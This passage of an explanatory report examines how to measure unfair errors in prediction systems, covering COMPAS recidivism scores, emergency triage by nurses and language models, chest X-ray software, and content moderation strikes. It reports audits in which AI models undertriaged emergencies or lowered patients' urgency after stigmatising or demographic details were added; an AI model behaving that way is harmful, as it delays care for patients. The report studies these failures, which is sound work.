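Northpointe's claim holds up fairly well for race. Downey compared new arrests at each of the ten scores and found COMPAS about equally calibrated for Black and white defendants, although Black defendants with scores of 3 and 4 had somewhat more new arrests, possibly by chance. The claim fails for sex, because women were substantially less likely than men to have a new arrest at every score. Downey estimates that women scored one or two points higher than men with the same actual risk. ProPublica found that 47.5% of women with a high score reoffended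 within two years, compared with 61.2% of men. Northpointe sold a separate version for women, but Broward County didn't use it.

### Why unequal base rates produce unequal errors

Northpointe was also right that its kind of fairness leads to the gap ProPublica found. Suppose two groups of 1,000 people have base rates of 51% and 39% for new arrests. In both groups, a score flags 60% of the people who will have a new arrest, and 60% of the people it flags do have one.

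In the first group, 510 people will have a new arrest, and the score flags 306 of them. Since those 306 are 60% of everyone flagged, the score also wrongly flags 204 people. The other 490 people in this group have no new arrest, so the false positive rate is 204 out of 490, or 42%. In the second group, 390 people will have a new arrest. The score flags 234 of them and wrongly flags 156 of the 610 people who have no new arrest, so the false positive rate is 26%. The rate is higher in the group with more new arrests because that group has more false alarms and fewer people without a new arrest.

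Chouldechova puts this in a formula. Precision here means the share of flagged people who really have the outcome.

false positive rate = [base rate / (1 − base rate)] × [(1 − precision) / precision] × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same precision but different base rates, they cannot have both the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. The only exception is a precision of 100%, which means no false alarms.

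Equal precision at one threshold is not quite the same as calibration, which concerns every score. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result for calibrated scores in 2016. They asked whether the people who have the outcome could get the same average score in both groups, and whether the people who don't have it could too. A short calculation shows why this fails. In a calibrated group the average score equals the base rate, *p*. If people with the outcome average *a* and people without it average *b*, then:

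*p* = *p* × *a* + (1 − *p*) × *b*

If *a* and *b* are the same in both groups but the base rates differ, this equation can hold for both groups only if *a* is 1 and *b* is 0, which means the score would have to predict everyone's future perfectly.

Downey calculated that if COMPAS's higher and low ratings had each carried the same chance of a new arrest for both groups, the false positive rates would have been about 53% for Black defendants and 17% for white defendants. The actual rates, 45% and 23%, were closer together because 35% of Black defendants with a low rating had a new arrest, compared with 29% of white defendants with that rating.

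Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, measure how large this trade-off is. They consider scores that are calibrated for the population as a whole, though not necessarily for each group. For a yes-or-no outcome, they prove that:

imbalance + miscalibration = mean squared error × difference in group share

Imbalance is the average gap in scores between members of the two groups who have the same outcome, and miscalibration is the average gap in outcomes between members who have the same score. Both averages give the most weight to cases where the groups overlap. Mean squared error measures how far the predicted risks are from the actual outcomes. The last term compares one group's share of the people who have the outcome with its share of the people who don't.

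Elzayn and Goldin also give a version for simple labels such as "low" and "higher risk". Black defendants make up 66% of the people with a new arrest in the table above and 55% of the people without one. With these counts, about 56% of the total unfairness comes from unequal error rates and 44% from ratings that meant different things. A designer who keeps the same accuracy can shift unfairness from one source to the other but cannot reduce the total. More accurate predictions would reduce it.

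Elzayn and Goldin tested this by training new models on the COMPAS data. The total fell as they gave the models more information about each defendant. Standard methods for making a model fairer tended to improve one measure while worsening another, and they raised the total when they reduced accuracy. The total can be misleading because unfairness in one direction cancels unfairness in the other. The strict trade-off also doesn't always apply to predictions with more than two possible outcomes, such as the number of days until a new arrest.

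### A fault in ProPublica's data

The counts above contain a mistake that researchers overlooked for three years. ProPublica collected arrest records up to the start of April 2016, so it could follow defendants for a full two years only if COMPAS had scored them by April 2014. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (Barenstein, 2019) found that ProPublica correctly applied this cutoff to people with no new arrest, but kept 998 people who had a new arrest and were scored after the cutoff.

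The extra people inflated the two-year rate of new arrests, which was 45.1% in ProPublica's file but 36.2% across all defendants. ProPublica's main finding still stands. The false positive rate doesn't change, because it counts only people with no new arrest, and Barenstein found little change in the false negative rate or overall accuracy.

The correction does more to weaken the claim that a higher-risk rating was usually right. In ProPublica's file, 61% of all defendants with that rating were arrested again. With a base rate of 36.2% and the same error rates, the figure would be about 52%. The correction also removes misses but no false alarms, so false alarms make up a larger share of the mistakes than the table shows.

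### The violent-crime score

COMPAS also produces a score for violent crime. When ProPublica counted medium and high scores as predictions of violence, the false positive rates were 38% for Black defendants and 18% for white defendants. The false negative rates were 38% for Black defendants and 63% for white defendants. Only about 20% of the people flagged were later arrested for a violent crime.

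Pollanen (2026), in *The Likelihood Ratio Wall*, counted only a "high risk" rating as a flag. This lowered the false positive rates to 14.2% for Black defendants and 4.9% for white defendants, but the ratio between them grew from about two to nearly three. At this threshold, 47% of the flags were correct. That figure may be too high, since Barenstein reports that ProPublica's file on violent crime has the same fault as the general one.

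Such a score's flags would be wrong much more often where violence is rarer. Pollanen puts the usual rate of new arrests for violent felonies before trial at 2% to 5%. The "high risk" rating flagged 39.6% of people who had a new violent arrest and 9.2% of those who didn't. If 30 of 1,000 defendants would have a violent arrest, the score would flag about 12 of them and about 89 others. Roughly one flag in eight would be right, so a court that jailed everyone flagged would hold eight or nine people to prevent one violent crime.

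Newer tools face the same difficulty. Pollanen describes a statewide check of the Public Safety Assessment, the most widely adopted modern tool. The tool's developer funded the check. Given one person who went on to have a violent arrest and one who didn't, the tool would give the first a higher score about 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss. That figure doesn't show which group gets more false alarms, but a tool this weak at telling people apart will produce many of them if courts use it to predict rare violence.

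### Errors in the arrest record

All these rates depend on the reference standard, the record or judgement that an evaluator treats as correct. For COMPAS, it is a new arrest. Police miss many crimes and sometimes arrest people who have done nothing. ProPublica also had to match scores to court records by name and date of birth, and found errors in 3.75% of a sample of 400 cases.

The larger problem is that police are more likely to arrest some people than others for the same crime. *The Overstated Cost of AI Fairness in Criminal Justice* (Cofone and Khern-am-nuai, 2026) cites figures showing that Black people are an estimated 12.5% of illegal drug users in the United States but 29% of those arrested for drug offences. It also cites a review of many studies, which found that police were more likely to arrest Black suspects than white ones.

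The true gap in false alarms could be wider than the one ProPublica found, but we can't tell from arrest records. If 100 of the 1,369 Black defendants listed in the table as correctly flagged had committed no new crime, they would become false positives, and the false positive rate for Black defendants would rise from 45% to 48%. If instead 100 of the 805 false positives had committed crimes that police never discovered, the rate would fall to 42%.

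Unequal policing can also distort the data behind a score. Pollanen illustrates this with hypothetical numbers for two groups who commit violent crimes equally often. Ten warning signs, such as past arrests, each appear in the records of 15% of the non-violent people in one group and 35% in the other, because police watch the second group more closely. A score that counts warning signs then has a false positive rate of 1.1% in the first group and 14.8% in the second. In the COMPAS data, Black defendants had an average of 3.54 recorded risk factors and white defendants 1.96. This difference fits the model, but it would also fit a real difference in behaviour.

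### Testing the 2026 reanalysis

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai use the COMPAS data to answer two arguments from defenders of the tool. One is that Black defendants score higher because they have more prior arrests, which predict new ones. The other is that a fairer score would endanger the public by releasing more people who go on to offend.

The article counters the first argument by reporting that being Black causes a risk score 12% to 19% higher, with other characteristics held equal. This range comes from giving more weight to under-represented kinds of people, matching Black people with similar people of other races, and using a machine-learning method that compares people within similar subgroups. These methods can adjust only for the information they have. The article says it controlled for criminal history, but its list of variables, which includes sex, year of birth, marital status and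 whether the person was in jail, contains no prior arrests, convictions or charges. The analysis therefore can't rule out the first argument's explanation.

ProPublica's older analysis is stronger on this point because it adjusted for the number of prior crimes, as well as age, sex, the seriousness of the charge and whether the person later reoffended. Black defendants were still 45% more likely than white defendants to get a medium or high score. But COMPAS draws on more than 130 questions, and any of those ProPublica left out could account for some of the difference.

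Cofone and Khern-am-nuai also conclude that AI models like COMPAS amplify the bias in their data. They trained a standard statistical model to predict which people had high COMPAS scores. Black people were 2.07 times as likely as others to have a high score in the data, and 2.66 times as likely in the model's predictions. But this model imitates COMPAS by learning from its scores, so the test can't show whether COMPAS itself amplified bias in the data Northpointe used to build it.

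A model that imitates the scores can also exaggerate the gap between groups simply by picking the likelier label for each person. Suppose 30% of one kind of defendant have high scores and 60% of another kind do. The model will label everyone in the first group low risk and everyone in the second high risk, so the original gap of 30 percentage points becomes 100.

To answer the public-safety argument, Cofone and Khern-am-nuai trained a model that had to rate similar shares of Black people and others as low risk. They compared its ratings with records of new arrests, using Barenstein's correction. Their tables call a low-risk rating "positive", so the labels below are reversed to match the usual meaning of a false alarm.

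| 1,244 people | Ordinary model | Model with equal shares rated low risk |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms | 90 | 3 |
| Misses | 231 | 421 |
| All errors | 321 | 424 |

The second model treated the groups alike by rating almost everyone low risk (1,221 of the 1,244 people). That removed nearly all the false alarms, but a court could get almost the same result by ignoring the score and releasing everyone.

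A second experiment, which aimed for equal error rates, gives the article better support. Total errors barely changed, from 292 to 300, but misses rose from 151 to 261 while false alarms fell from 141 to 39. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai argue that reducing false alarms need not mean more misses, and in principle a better model could reduce both, but neither of their experiments did.

They reply that many of these misses may not be real, because the only evidence for them is a biased arrest record. They are right that a model can become worse at predicting arrests without becoming worse at predicting crime. But to show that the change does the public no harm, they would need to know how many of the extra arrests were of people who had committed no serious crime. Misses also rose among people who weren't Black, from 124 to 171 in the first experiment, and bias against Black people in arrests can't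 explain that increase.

They also dispute that base rates really differ, citing research that found no racial difference in violent offending after adjusting for neighbourhood and economic conditions. Even if that finding is correct, Chouldechova's result still holds, because her formula uses the unadjusted rates.

### Error patterns as grounds for disclosure

Cofone and Strandburg propose treating disparate asymmetry, a difference between groups in the mix of false alarms and misses, as a warning sign. Using the counts this way doesn't require settling what caused them.

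Companies and agencies often keep secret how a system works, to protect trade secrets or to stop people from gaming it. Cofone and Strandburg argue that this secrecy can also hide a system that serves its operator at the public's expense. They want strong disparities or asymmetries to create a legal presumption in favour of disclosure. The operator would have to explain the pattern or reveal more about the system, such as the characteristics of its training data and its main design choices. A regulator could require disclosure in stages and show the more sensitive details only to certain people. Publishing the error counts does not reveal the system's formula or help anyone game it.

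This trigger would catch many systems whose operators had done nothing wrong, such as the college software described earlier, because any imperfect score can produce such a pattern when base rates differ. Cofone and Strandburg allow for this by letting the operator rebut the presumption, and an obvious defence would be that the base rates differ. A court could then ask how the operator measured them. For COMPAS the measure is arrests, so the defence would depend on the same disputed record as the score.

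The proposal would also make audits possible in more places. ProPublica chose Broward County partly because Florida has strong open-records laws, which let its reporters obtain the scores. Without such laws, outsiders can't count each group's false alarms and misses unless the operator publishes them.

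## Measuring the direction and size of errors: emergency triage

COMPAS's predictions were either right or wrong, so its mistakes had a direction but no size. Mistakes in hospital triage have a direction and a size, because a rating can be too low by one level or by three.

More than 70% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), according to *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023). The ESI has five levels, and a lower number means a more urgent case.

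| Level | Patient |
|---|---|
| 1 | Needs immediate life-saving treatment |
| 2 | High-risk, newly confused or drowsy, or in severe pain or distress |
| 3 | Stable, but likely to need two or more resources |
| 4 | Stable, and likely to need one resource |
| 5 | Stable, and likely to need none |

A resource is a type of test or treatment, such as blood tests, an X-ray or fluids through a drip. Three different blood tests count as one resource, and crutches or a pill count as none.

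Undertriage means rating a patient as less urgent than they are, and overtriage means rating them as more urgent. A man having a heart attack who is rated level 3 may sit in the waiting room while his heart muscle dies. A man with a sprained ankle who is rated level 2 may have some needless tests, but most of the harm falls on whoever needed his bed, and he can benefit from seeing a doctor sooner. A comparison between groups that adds the two errors together therefore combines errors that harm a group's members with errors that can help them.

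### How often nurses get it wrong

Any fair judgement of an AI system needs a human baseline. Sax and colleagues studied 5.3 million adult visits to 21 emergency departments in northern California between 2016 and 2020. They compared the triage level each nurse chose with the care the patient later received. They counted it as undertriage if a level 3 patient ended up on a ventilator, and as overtriage if a level 2 patient used fewer than two resources.

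Nurses overtriaged 28.9% of patients and undertriaged 3.3%, so they got about a third of visits wrong. The undertriage rate is low only because few emergency patients are critically ill. Among patients who needed a critical intervention, nurses assigned 65.9% to level 1 or 2, a false negative rate of about 34%. They assigned some stroke patients who needed clot-dissolving drugs to level 4.

Much of the undertriage was less serious, such as a patient assigned to level 4 who turned out to need two kinds of test. Sax and colleagues classed about a third of it as "meaningful", mostly patients assigned to level 3 or 4 who needed a critical intervention. Meaningful undertriage occurred in about 1.1% of all visits, the study's closest figure to a severe-error rate.

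The study's counts give these rates for some of the groups:

| Group | Undertriage | Overtriage | All mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% | 26.0% | 29.1% |
| Black | 4.0% | 34.6% | 38.6% |
| Men | 3.7% | 29.7% | 33.4% |
| Women | 3.0% | 28.3% | 31.3% |
| Aged 18 to 29 | 3.3% | 41.1% | 44.4% |
| Aged 80 or over | 3.0% | 16.6% | 19.6% |

Triage errors were more than twice as common among young adults as among the oldest patients. Nearly all of that difference was overtriage, and the two groups' undertriage rates were almost the same. Black patients were both undertriaged and overtriaged more often than white patients. After adjustment for factors including age, vital signs, other illnesses and the hospital, their risk of undertriage was still 18.5% higher and their risk of overtriage 4.6% higher. Women had a 19% lower risk of undertriage than men after the same adjustment.

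The result for women is weaker than it looks, because the reference standard is the care that patients received. If nobody recognises a woman's heart attack and the hospital sends her home, her record shows no critical intervention and the visit can count as correct triage. The study also covers only version 4 of the index, and version 5 came out in 2023 with new training material on bias.

Two other studies of hospital records suggest where the racial gap comes from. *Racial Differences in Triage for Emergency Department Patients with Subjective Chief Complaints* (Peitzman, Carreras Tartak and colleagues, 2023) covers 297,355 visits to a city teaching hospital that sends patients to separate areas by urgency. Among patients who ended up in the most urgent area, the odds of having started in a less urgent one were 1.47 times as high for Black patients as for white patients, and 1.27 times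 as high for Hispanic patients as for white patients. The gap was statistically clear only for complaints that depend on the patient's own account, such as chest pain or breathlessness. A protocol decides where patients with a stroke alert go, and all of them went straight to the most urgent area. The samples for fever and low blood pressure were too small to rule out a gap. Women had slightly higher odds than men of having started in a less urgent area, the opposite of the Californian pattern.

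*Race and Ethnicity and Primary Language in Emergency Department Triage* (Joseph, Kennedy and colleagues, 2023) compared patients who came to seven hospitals with the same complaint. For chest pain, the average triage level was 2.55 for white patients, 2.62 for Black patients and 2.68 for Hispanic patients, with higher numbers meaning less urgent. Yet doctors then gave the Black and Hispanic patients more intensive work-ups, which suggests that nurses had underrated the urgency of their cases. White patients were much older on average, but a smaller gap in levels remained among patients under 50.

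An average gap of 0.13 levels is hard to interpret because it would be about the same whether nurses rated 13 in every 100 Hispanic patients one level less urgent, or four or five in every 100 three levels less urgent.

### Separating direction from size

A few simple measures keep this information. Aljohani, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage*, define them for counterfactual tests, in which researchers run the same case twice with one detail changed, such as the patient's sex, and compare the answers. The starting point is:

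change in level = level with the new detail − level without it

Level 1 is the most urgent, so a positive change means the new detail made the patient seem less urgent. The undertriage shift is the share of cases with a positive change, and the overtriage shift is the share with a negative one. Aljohani and colleagues also report the share of cases that move by more than one level, the average change, and the average size of the change regardless of direction.

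Suppose a model rates ten patients, and a new detail moves two of them from level 2 to 3, one from 2 to 4 and one from 3 to 2. The undertriage shift is 30%, the overtriage shift is 10%, and 10% of patients move by more than one level. The average change is +0.3 levels, or 0.5 levels if direction is ignored.

An auditor who reported only the average change could miss almost all of the changes in a model's answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, changed its answer in 41% of the tests that Aljohani and colleagues ran. Half of the changes went in each direction, so the average change was −0.009 levels, which makes the model look almost perfectly stable. The average size of the change, regardless of direction, was 0.68 levels.

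The same subtraction measures mistakes when an answer is compared with the correct one instead of with a second run. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) uses this method on a four-level scale where higher numbers are more urgent, so a positive value means overtriage. The chatbots also rated their own confidence, which was high for all 23 emergencies they undertriaged, so a hospital couldn't have used it to find the worst mistakes.

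### Changing the patient's sex

*EQUITRIAGE* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested how language models respond to a change in the patient's sex. Young and Matthews built short case descriptions from real records at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, including each patient's age, sex, complaint, vital signs and medicines, and added invented first names. They copied each case with the sex and name changed, leaving out the few cases, such as prostate complaints, where the change made no sense. Five language models rated 9,346 pairs under four sets of instructions, producing 374,275 ratings.

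The female-to-male ratio in the table is the number of pairs in which the woman got the less urgent rating divided by the number in which the man did. A ratio of 1 means that women and men got the less urgent rating equally often.

| Model | Answer changed | Female-to-male ratio | Answer changed with name, age and sex removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-Nano | 9.9% | 1.11 | 4.8% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 11.7% | 1.34 | 0.5% |
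| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 12.0% | 2.15 | 11.9% |
| Mistral-Small-3.2 | 12.7% | 0.92 | 13.5% |
| Nemotron-3-Super | 43.8% | 0.92 | 63.5% |

DeepSeek and GPT-4.1-Nano changed their answers about equally often, but only DeepSeek clearly disadvantaged women. It gave the woman the less urgent rating in roughly 8% of pairs and the man in roughly 4%. The gap was much wider for chest pain, where DeepSeek rated the woman less urgent in 91 pairs and the man in 10, a ratio of 9.1. Gemini's ratio was 4.83.

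The results in the last column are a reason to doubt those in the first. With name, age and sex removed, the two descriptions in a pair should be identical, so a model that still changes its answer is probably just giving different answers to the same question. Most of the changes by DeepSeek, Mistral and Nemotron may have been random even before these details were removed, which is a simpler explanation than Young and Matthews' conclusion that removing them failed to stabilise the models. The researchers tested for random changes only with Gemini, which changed its answer in 2 of 499 repeat runs. Nemotron's 43.8% is therefore poor evidence of bias.

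Random changes can't explain DeepSeek's ratio of 2.15, because they should go against women and men equally often. They probably make the tilt look weaker than it is. Once the details were gone, the ratio fell to 1.00, as it should when nothing distinguishes the two versions.

Removing the details also discards useful information, because age matters in triage. DeepSeek's agreement with the nurses' ratings fell from 0.54 to 0.45 on a form of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones, while Gemini's barely changed. A record can still reveal a patient's background through indirect details. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) tested 32 such details and found that models discriminated based on them.

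Instructions to ignore demographics lowered Gemini's ratio from 1.34 to 1.10 but left DeepSeek's at 2.12. Asking the models to reason step by step made all five agree less with the nurses. Gemini then put 93% of patients at level 1, and its ratio became 1.00. A hospital that followed those ratings would have treated women and men alike, but with little help in deciding whom to treat first.

Young and Matthews warn that their figures measure disagreement between two answers, not harm. When DeepSeek put a woman at level 3 and her male copy at level 2, his rating may have been the wrong one. They add that a written summary leaves out much of what a nurse uses, such as how the patient looks, walks and breathes.

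### Adding a detail to a child's record

EQUITRIAGE counts every change of triage level equally, whatever its size. An October 2026 audit by Aljohani and colleagues also measured how large the changes were. They gave ten open models 352 real cases from a children's emergency department, then added one line about the child's background, such as "Requires interpreter at triage". They told the models to ignore such information. The researchers first ran every case five times and dropped one model that gave the same answer all five times in fewer than 4% of cases. The other nine were almost perfectly consistent, so random variation explains little of the results that follow.

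The table shows what happened in six of the models when the added line concerned race or language.

| Model | No change | Less urgent | More urgent | Moved more than one level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, retrained for triage | 95.4% | 3.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% |
| MedLLaMA2-7B | 89.5% | 0.6% | 9.9% | 1.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80.8% | 10.0% | 9.2% | 1.5% |
| MedGemma-27B-IT | 59.5% | 31.3% | 9.1% | 29.7% |
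| GPT-OSS-120B | 47.2% | 21.3% | 31.5% | 19.7% |
| MedGemma-27B-Text-IT | 28.3% | 27.4% | 44.3% | 54.9% |

MedGemma-27B-IT, which Google built for medical use, changed its answer less often than GPT-OSS-120B. But its changes were larger, and in three quarters of them it rated the child's case as less urgent. Ranking the two models by how often they changed their answers would make the more dangerous one look better.

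The shifts also depended on the type of case. On 245 textbook-style descriptions, MedGemma-27B-IT moved only 3.3% of patients by more than one level, while MedGemma-27B-Text-IT still moved 53.9%.

These figures overstate the effect of race and language because they compare cases that had an added line with original cases that had none. Even the word "White" changed the ordinary Qwen model's answer in 16% of cases, while "Non-Hispanic Black" changed it in 19%. It is better to compare two versions of the same detail. A line saying that the family had stable housing lowered the child's urgency rating in 18.2% of cases and raised it in 0.6%. A line saying that the family was homeless lowered the rating in 2.6% and raised it in 15.6%. Ratings were also lowered more often for children from high-income neighbourhoods than for children from poor ones. If these results carried over to a real hospital,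 better-off children would be undertriaged more often.

A model could pass this test by ignoring everything after the main description. To check for this, the researchers added medical facts that ought to change the answer. When they added that the child was having a seizure, the retrained Qwen model raised the urgency in every case, while the ordinary version did so in 86% of cases. But the retrained model was trained partly on urgency levels that nurses assigned, so it could be stable and still repeat nurses' mistakes.

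Some changes in these tests aren't bias, since arrival by ambulance can be a real sign of danger. But an overnight rush doesn't make a child less ill, and mentioning one led the retrained model to lower the urgency in 10.5% of cases.

### ChatGPT Health and missed emergencies

Patients can now ask a chatbot how urgently they need care. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health in January 2026, and the next month Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it undertriaged 52% of emergencies, advising less urgent care than the patient needed. They wrote 60 cases and made 16 versions of each by varying the patient's race and sex, whether the patient faced an obstacle to getting care, and whether a friend or relative played down the symptoms. Each of the 960 answers recommended one of four levels of care, from staying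 at home to going to the emergency department now.

The 52% comes from 33 of 64 answers, all about versions of only four cases. Two cases described worsening asthma and two described diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 answers. In all 33, ChatGPT Health advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. There was no undertriage in a further 128 answers about strokes and other textbook emergencies.

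Ramaswamy and colleagues found no significant effect of race or sex. The undertriage rate was 17.0% for Black patients and 14.3% for white patients, but the data are consistent with a rate for Black patients anywhere from 8 percentage points lower to 14 points higher. In one version of the ketoacidosis case, ChatGPT Health undertriaged four of eight Black patients and one of eight white patients. That difference could easily be chance, but it would be serious if it held up in a larger test.

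In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) questioned the 52% figure. They ran one version of each of the same 60 cases through six general-purpose models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but did not test ChatGPT Health. On the four emergency cases, the models undertriaged 17% of the time when the cases kept their original wording and the models had to choose a letter. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's words and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%.

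All of those free answers told the patient to get care the same day. The scale has no level between "within 24–48 hours" and "emergency department now", so the graders put same-day advice in the less urgent level. A gap at the urgent end of a severity scale can make a small mistake count as a serious one. The answer format can also have the opposite effect. On a differently written asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in 4 of 25 runs when it had to pick a letter and in all 25 when it could write freely.

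Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't compare groups of patients, but their results mean that an evaluator should use the same format for every group. If one group's cases came from forms and another's from free conversation, the format alone could create a gap between the groups.

### Stigmatising labels and vague symptoms

In EQUITRIAGE and the children's audit, a changed answer was not necessarily a worse one. The ChatGPT Health study could identify worse answers, but only by comparing answers with doctors' judgements of invented cases. *Outcome-grounded effect of clinically stigmatizing information on large language model emergency triage prioritization* used real patients whose later condition was known. Philip Jarrett and colleagues published this October 2026 study in npj Digital Medicine, and UT Southwestern announced it in *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect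 human biases* (2026).

*Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) describes how researchers took records from two US hospitals and paired patients who looked equally sick on arrival, although only one of them later got worse. They asked several models which patient should come first. With neutral records, the models well over half the time chose the patient who later got worse. The researchers then added a single detail to that patient's record and asked again. A switch to the other patient was a harmful mistake because it delayed care for the one who would get worse.

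Calling the patient a frequent visitor to the emergency department caused harmful switches in every model and at both hospitals, in up to 9.4% of comparisons. A history of psychiatric emergencies caused them in up to 9.5%. Stigmatising phrases caused harmful switches 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more often than neutral phrases with the same meaning. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) also report in *Artificial Intolerance* that stigmatising language in doctors' notes skews language models' decisions.

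Adding race, language or insurance status caused no consistent harm across the study's 221,556 comparisons. But if doctors write "frequent visitor" in some groups' records more often than in others', those groups will have more of the harmful switches, even if race itself never changes the model's output. The results also varied a lot by model. In the children's audit, a psychiatric history made the ordinary Qwen model rate patients as more urgent rather than less.

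Errors in triaging women's heart attacks may be harder to test for. In the opinion column *AI Needs to Be Trained to Sort Patients Better*, Basu (2026) argues that triage systems fail the woman who says only that she feels "just off". EQUITRIAGE can't settle the question. It found that two models rated the same chest-pain complaint as less urgent in a woman, but Basu's patient never mentions chest pain. Changing her sex and keeping her words the same would therefore not reveal the problem. An evaluator would need the words that women and men with confirmed heart attacks used when they arrived.

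Such a test should also cover all ages. Young and Matthews cite research in which women under 50 who went to hospital with a heart attack were more than twice as likely to die there as men of the same age, a difference that faded in older patients. Gemini's tilt had the opposite age pattern, with a ratio of 0.91 for patients aged 18 to 44 and 2.13 for those 65 or over. An audit limited to younger patients, the group in which humans are known to do badly, would have missed it.

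### False reassurance from chest X-rays

Some hospitals use software to sort X-rays so that a radiologist sees the worrying ones first. The severe mistake is to label a sick patient's image "no finding", which sends it to the back of the queue. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a radiologist's time.

The best-known study of this mistake is *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, which Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues published in 2021. They trained models on three large public collections of chest X-rays, separately and combined, and measured how often each model labelled a sick patient "no finding". They call this a false positive rate because they treat "no finding" as the positive answer, but in the terms used here it is a false negative rate for disease.

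The models missed disease more often in women, Black and Hispanic patients, people under 20, and patients on Medicaid, the US public insurance for people with low incomes. The rate tended to be higher still for people in two of these groups, as it was for Hispanic women. The groups with more missed disease also tended to have fewer false alarms, so the models leaned towards calling them healthy rather than just being less accurate for them.

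In a 2022 reply, Mélanie Bernhardt, Charles Jones and Ben Glocker argued that flaws in the data could produce the same pattern. Software had extracted the diagnoses treated as correct from radiologists' written reports, and may have made more mistakes for some groups than others. Disease was also more common in some groups, and as with COMPAS, such differences can lead to different error rates at a single threshold.

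Newer models still have this problem. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025), Yuzhe Yang and colleagues tested models that learn from X-rays together with their reports. Compared with board-certified radiologists, the models more often missed disease in marginalised groups, and they missed it even more often in people who belonged to more than one of these groups, such as Black women. The comparison with radiologists shows that the gap doesn't come only from some patients' images being harder to read.

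### Swapped cases, real records and patient outcomes

| Evidence | What it can show | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Swapped cases | That one detail changed the answer | Which answer was right (unless experts have judged the case), and any harm that comes from how patients describe their symptoms |
| Real records | How often each group's ratings differed from the care its members later received | Needs that nobody recognised, and the reason for a gap |
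| Patient outcomes | Whether low ratings went to people who then got worse | Mistakes that staff caught in time |

Outcomes are imperfect evidence of whether a triage rating was right, because triage itself affects them. If a nurse rates a patient as urgent and quick treatment prevents a crisis, the rating may look like overtriage in the record. Jarrett and colleagues avoided part of this problem because their models were not involved in treating the patients. They also changed a detail in cases with known outcomes, so their results show both what changed the models' answer and whether that change was harmful.

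There is less evidence from systems in everyday use. *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour and El-Banna, 2026) reviewed 27 studies of AI and remote triage. AI models were good at predicting which patients would become critically ill, but most studies reported little about how the models performed at the thresholds a hospital would use. The review projects 12 to 38 fewer missed critical illnesses and 45 to 120 more false alarms per 10,000 visits. Its fairness findings are also projections, not observed outcomes for different groups.

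At least one hospital department has tried such a tool in practice. *Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Cheng, 2026) summarises an evaluation by Taylor and colleagues, in which nurses with the tool were better at spotting patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster. To find a severity gap there, the hospital would have to count the critically ill patients in each group who were still rated too low, and record by how many levels.

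## Following a mistake to its penalty: content moderation

In content moderation, the label a platform puts on a post largely determines what happens next, whereas a wrong triage rating does harm through what the staff do in response. Facebook may label a post as spam, hate speech, support for terrorism or child sexual exploitation. The penalty can be removal of the post, a strike (a mark against the account), a permanent ban or a report to the authorities. When Facebook wrongly removes a harmless post, one person may lose a holiday photo that was mislabelled as spam, while another may lose a business and be accused of exploiting children.

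An evaluator has to record both the label and the penalty, because either can be wrong on its own. Software may label a mildly rude post as a terrorist threat, or choose the right label but trigger a penalty far out of proportion to the offence. The Integrity Institute's *Response to Meta's Account Disabling Policies Under Oversight Board Review* suggests a rough order for penalties. People generally see action against an account as more serious than action against a post, and a permanent penalty as more serious than a temporary one.

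### How one wrong flag grows

The Oversight Board's *Account Ban for Targeting Public Figures* (2026), a decision by the body that Meta set up to review its moderation, describes two routes to a permanent ban. Under the first, which covers most violations, Meta removes the post and sometimes issues a strike, which expires after a year. The first strike usually brings only a warning, and further strikes bring restrictions. Meta disables the account when it reaches a set number of ordinary strikes or a separate number of severe ones. Under the second route, which the Board calls "one and done", Meta can disable an account after a single post for the gravest violations, such as posting child sexual exploitation.

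Suppose a journalist quotes an armed group's statement on Facebook, and software wrongly labels her post as support for terrorism. Facebook removes the post and gives her a strike. A successful appeal would restore the post and erase the strike, but if she doesn't appeal, perhaps because she is covering a war, the strike stays. The next wrong flag then brings a heavier penalty than the first, even if the second post is just as harmless. If the software had mistaken her first post for child exploitation, she could have lost her account that day.

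Strikes can turn a modest difference in false alarms into a large difference in bans. Imagine a platform that bans anyone with five strikes in a year, and two groups whose members each publish 200 harmless posts a year. The software wrongly flags 1% of the first group's posts and 2% of the second's. If the mistakes fall at random and nobody appeals, about 5% of the first group and 37% of the second will lose their accounts, so doubling the rate of false alarms makes a ban about seven times as likely.

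Users may struggle to tell how close they are to a ban. The Oversight Board found that Meta listed a 30-day restriction after five strikes on one page and after ten on another. It also found few steps between mild and severe penalties on Instagram, where Meta stops repeat offenders from broadcasting live but doesn't suspend them before banning them. Many users never broadcast live, so the ban may be the first penalty they feel.

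A label can also lead to a police investigation. US law requires platforms to report apparent child sexual abuse material to the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children, which passes reports to law enforcement. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) counts more than 2.6 million such reports on child exploitation in the last quarter of 2025. In 2022 the New York Times described a mistaken report about a father in San Francisco who had photographed his small son's swollen genitals for a doctor. Google's software had flagged the pictures. The police investigated him and found no crime, but Google still refused to restore his account.

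### Arabic and Hebrew in May 2021

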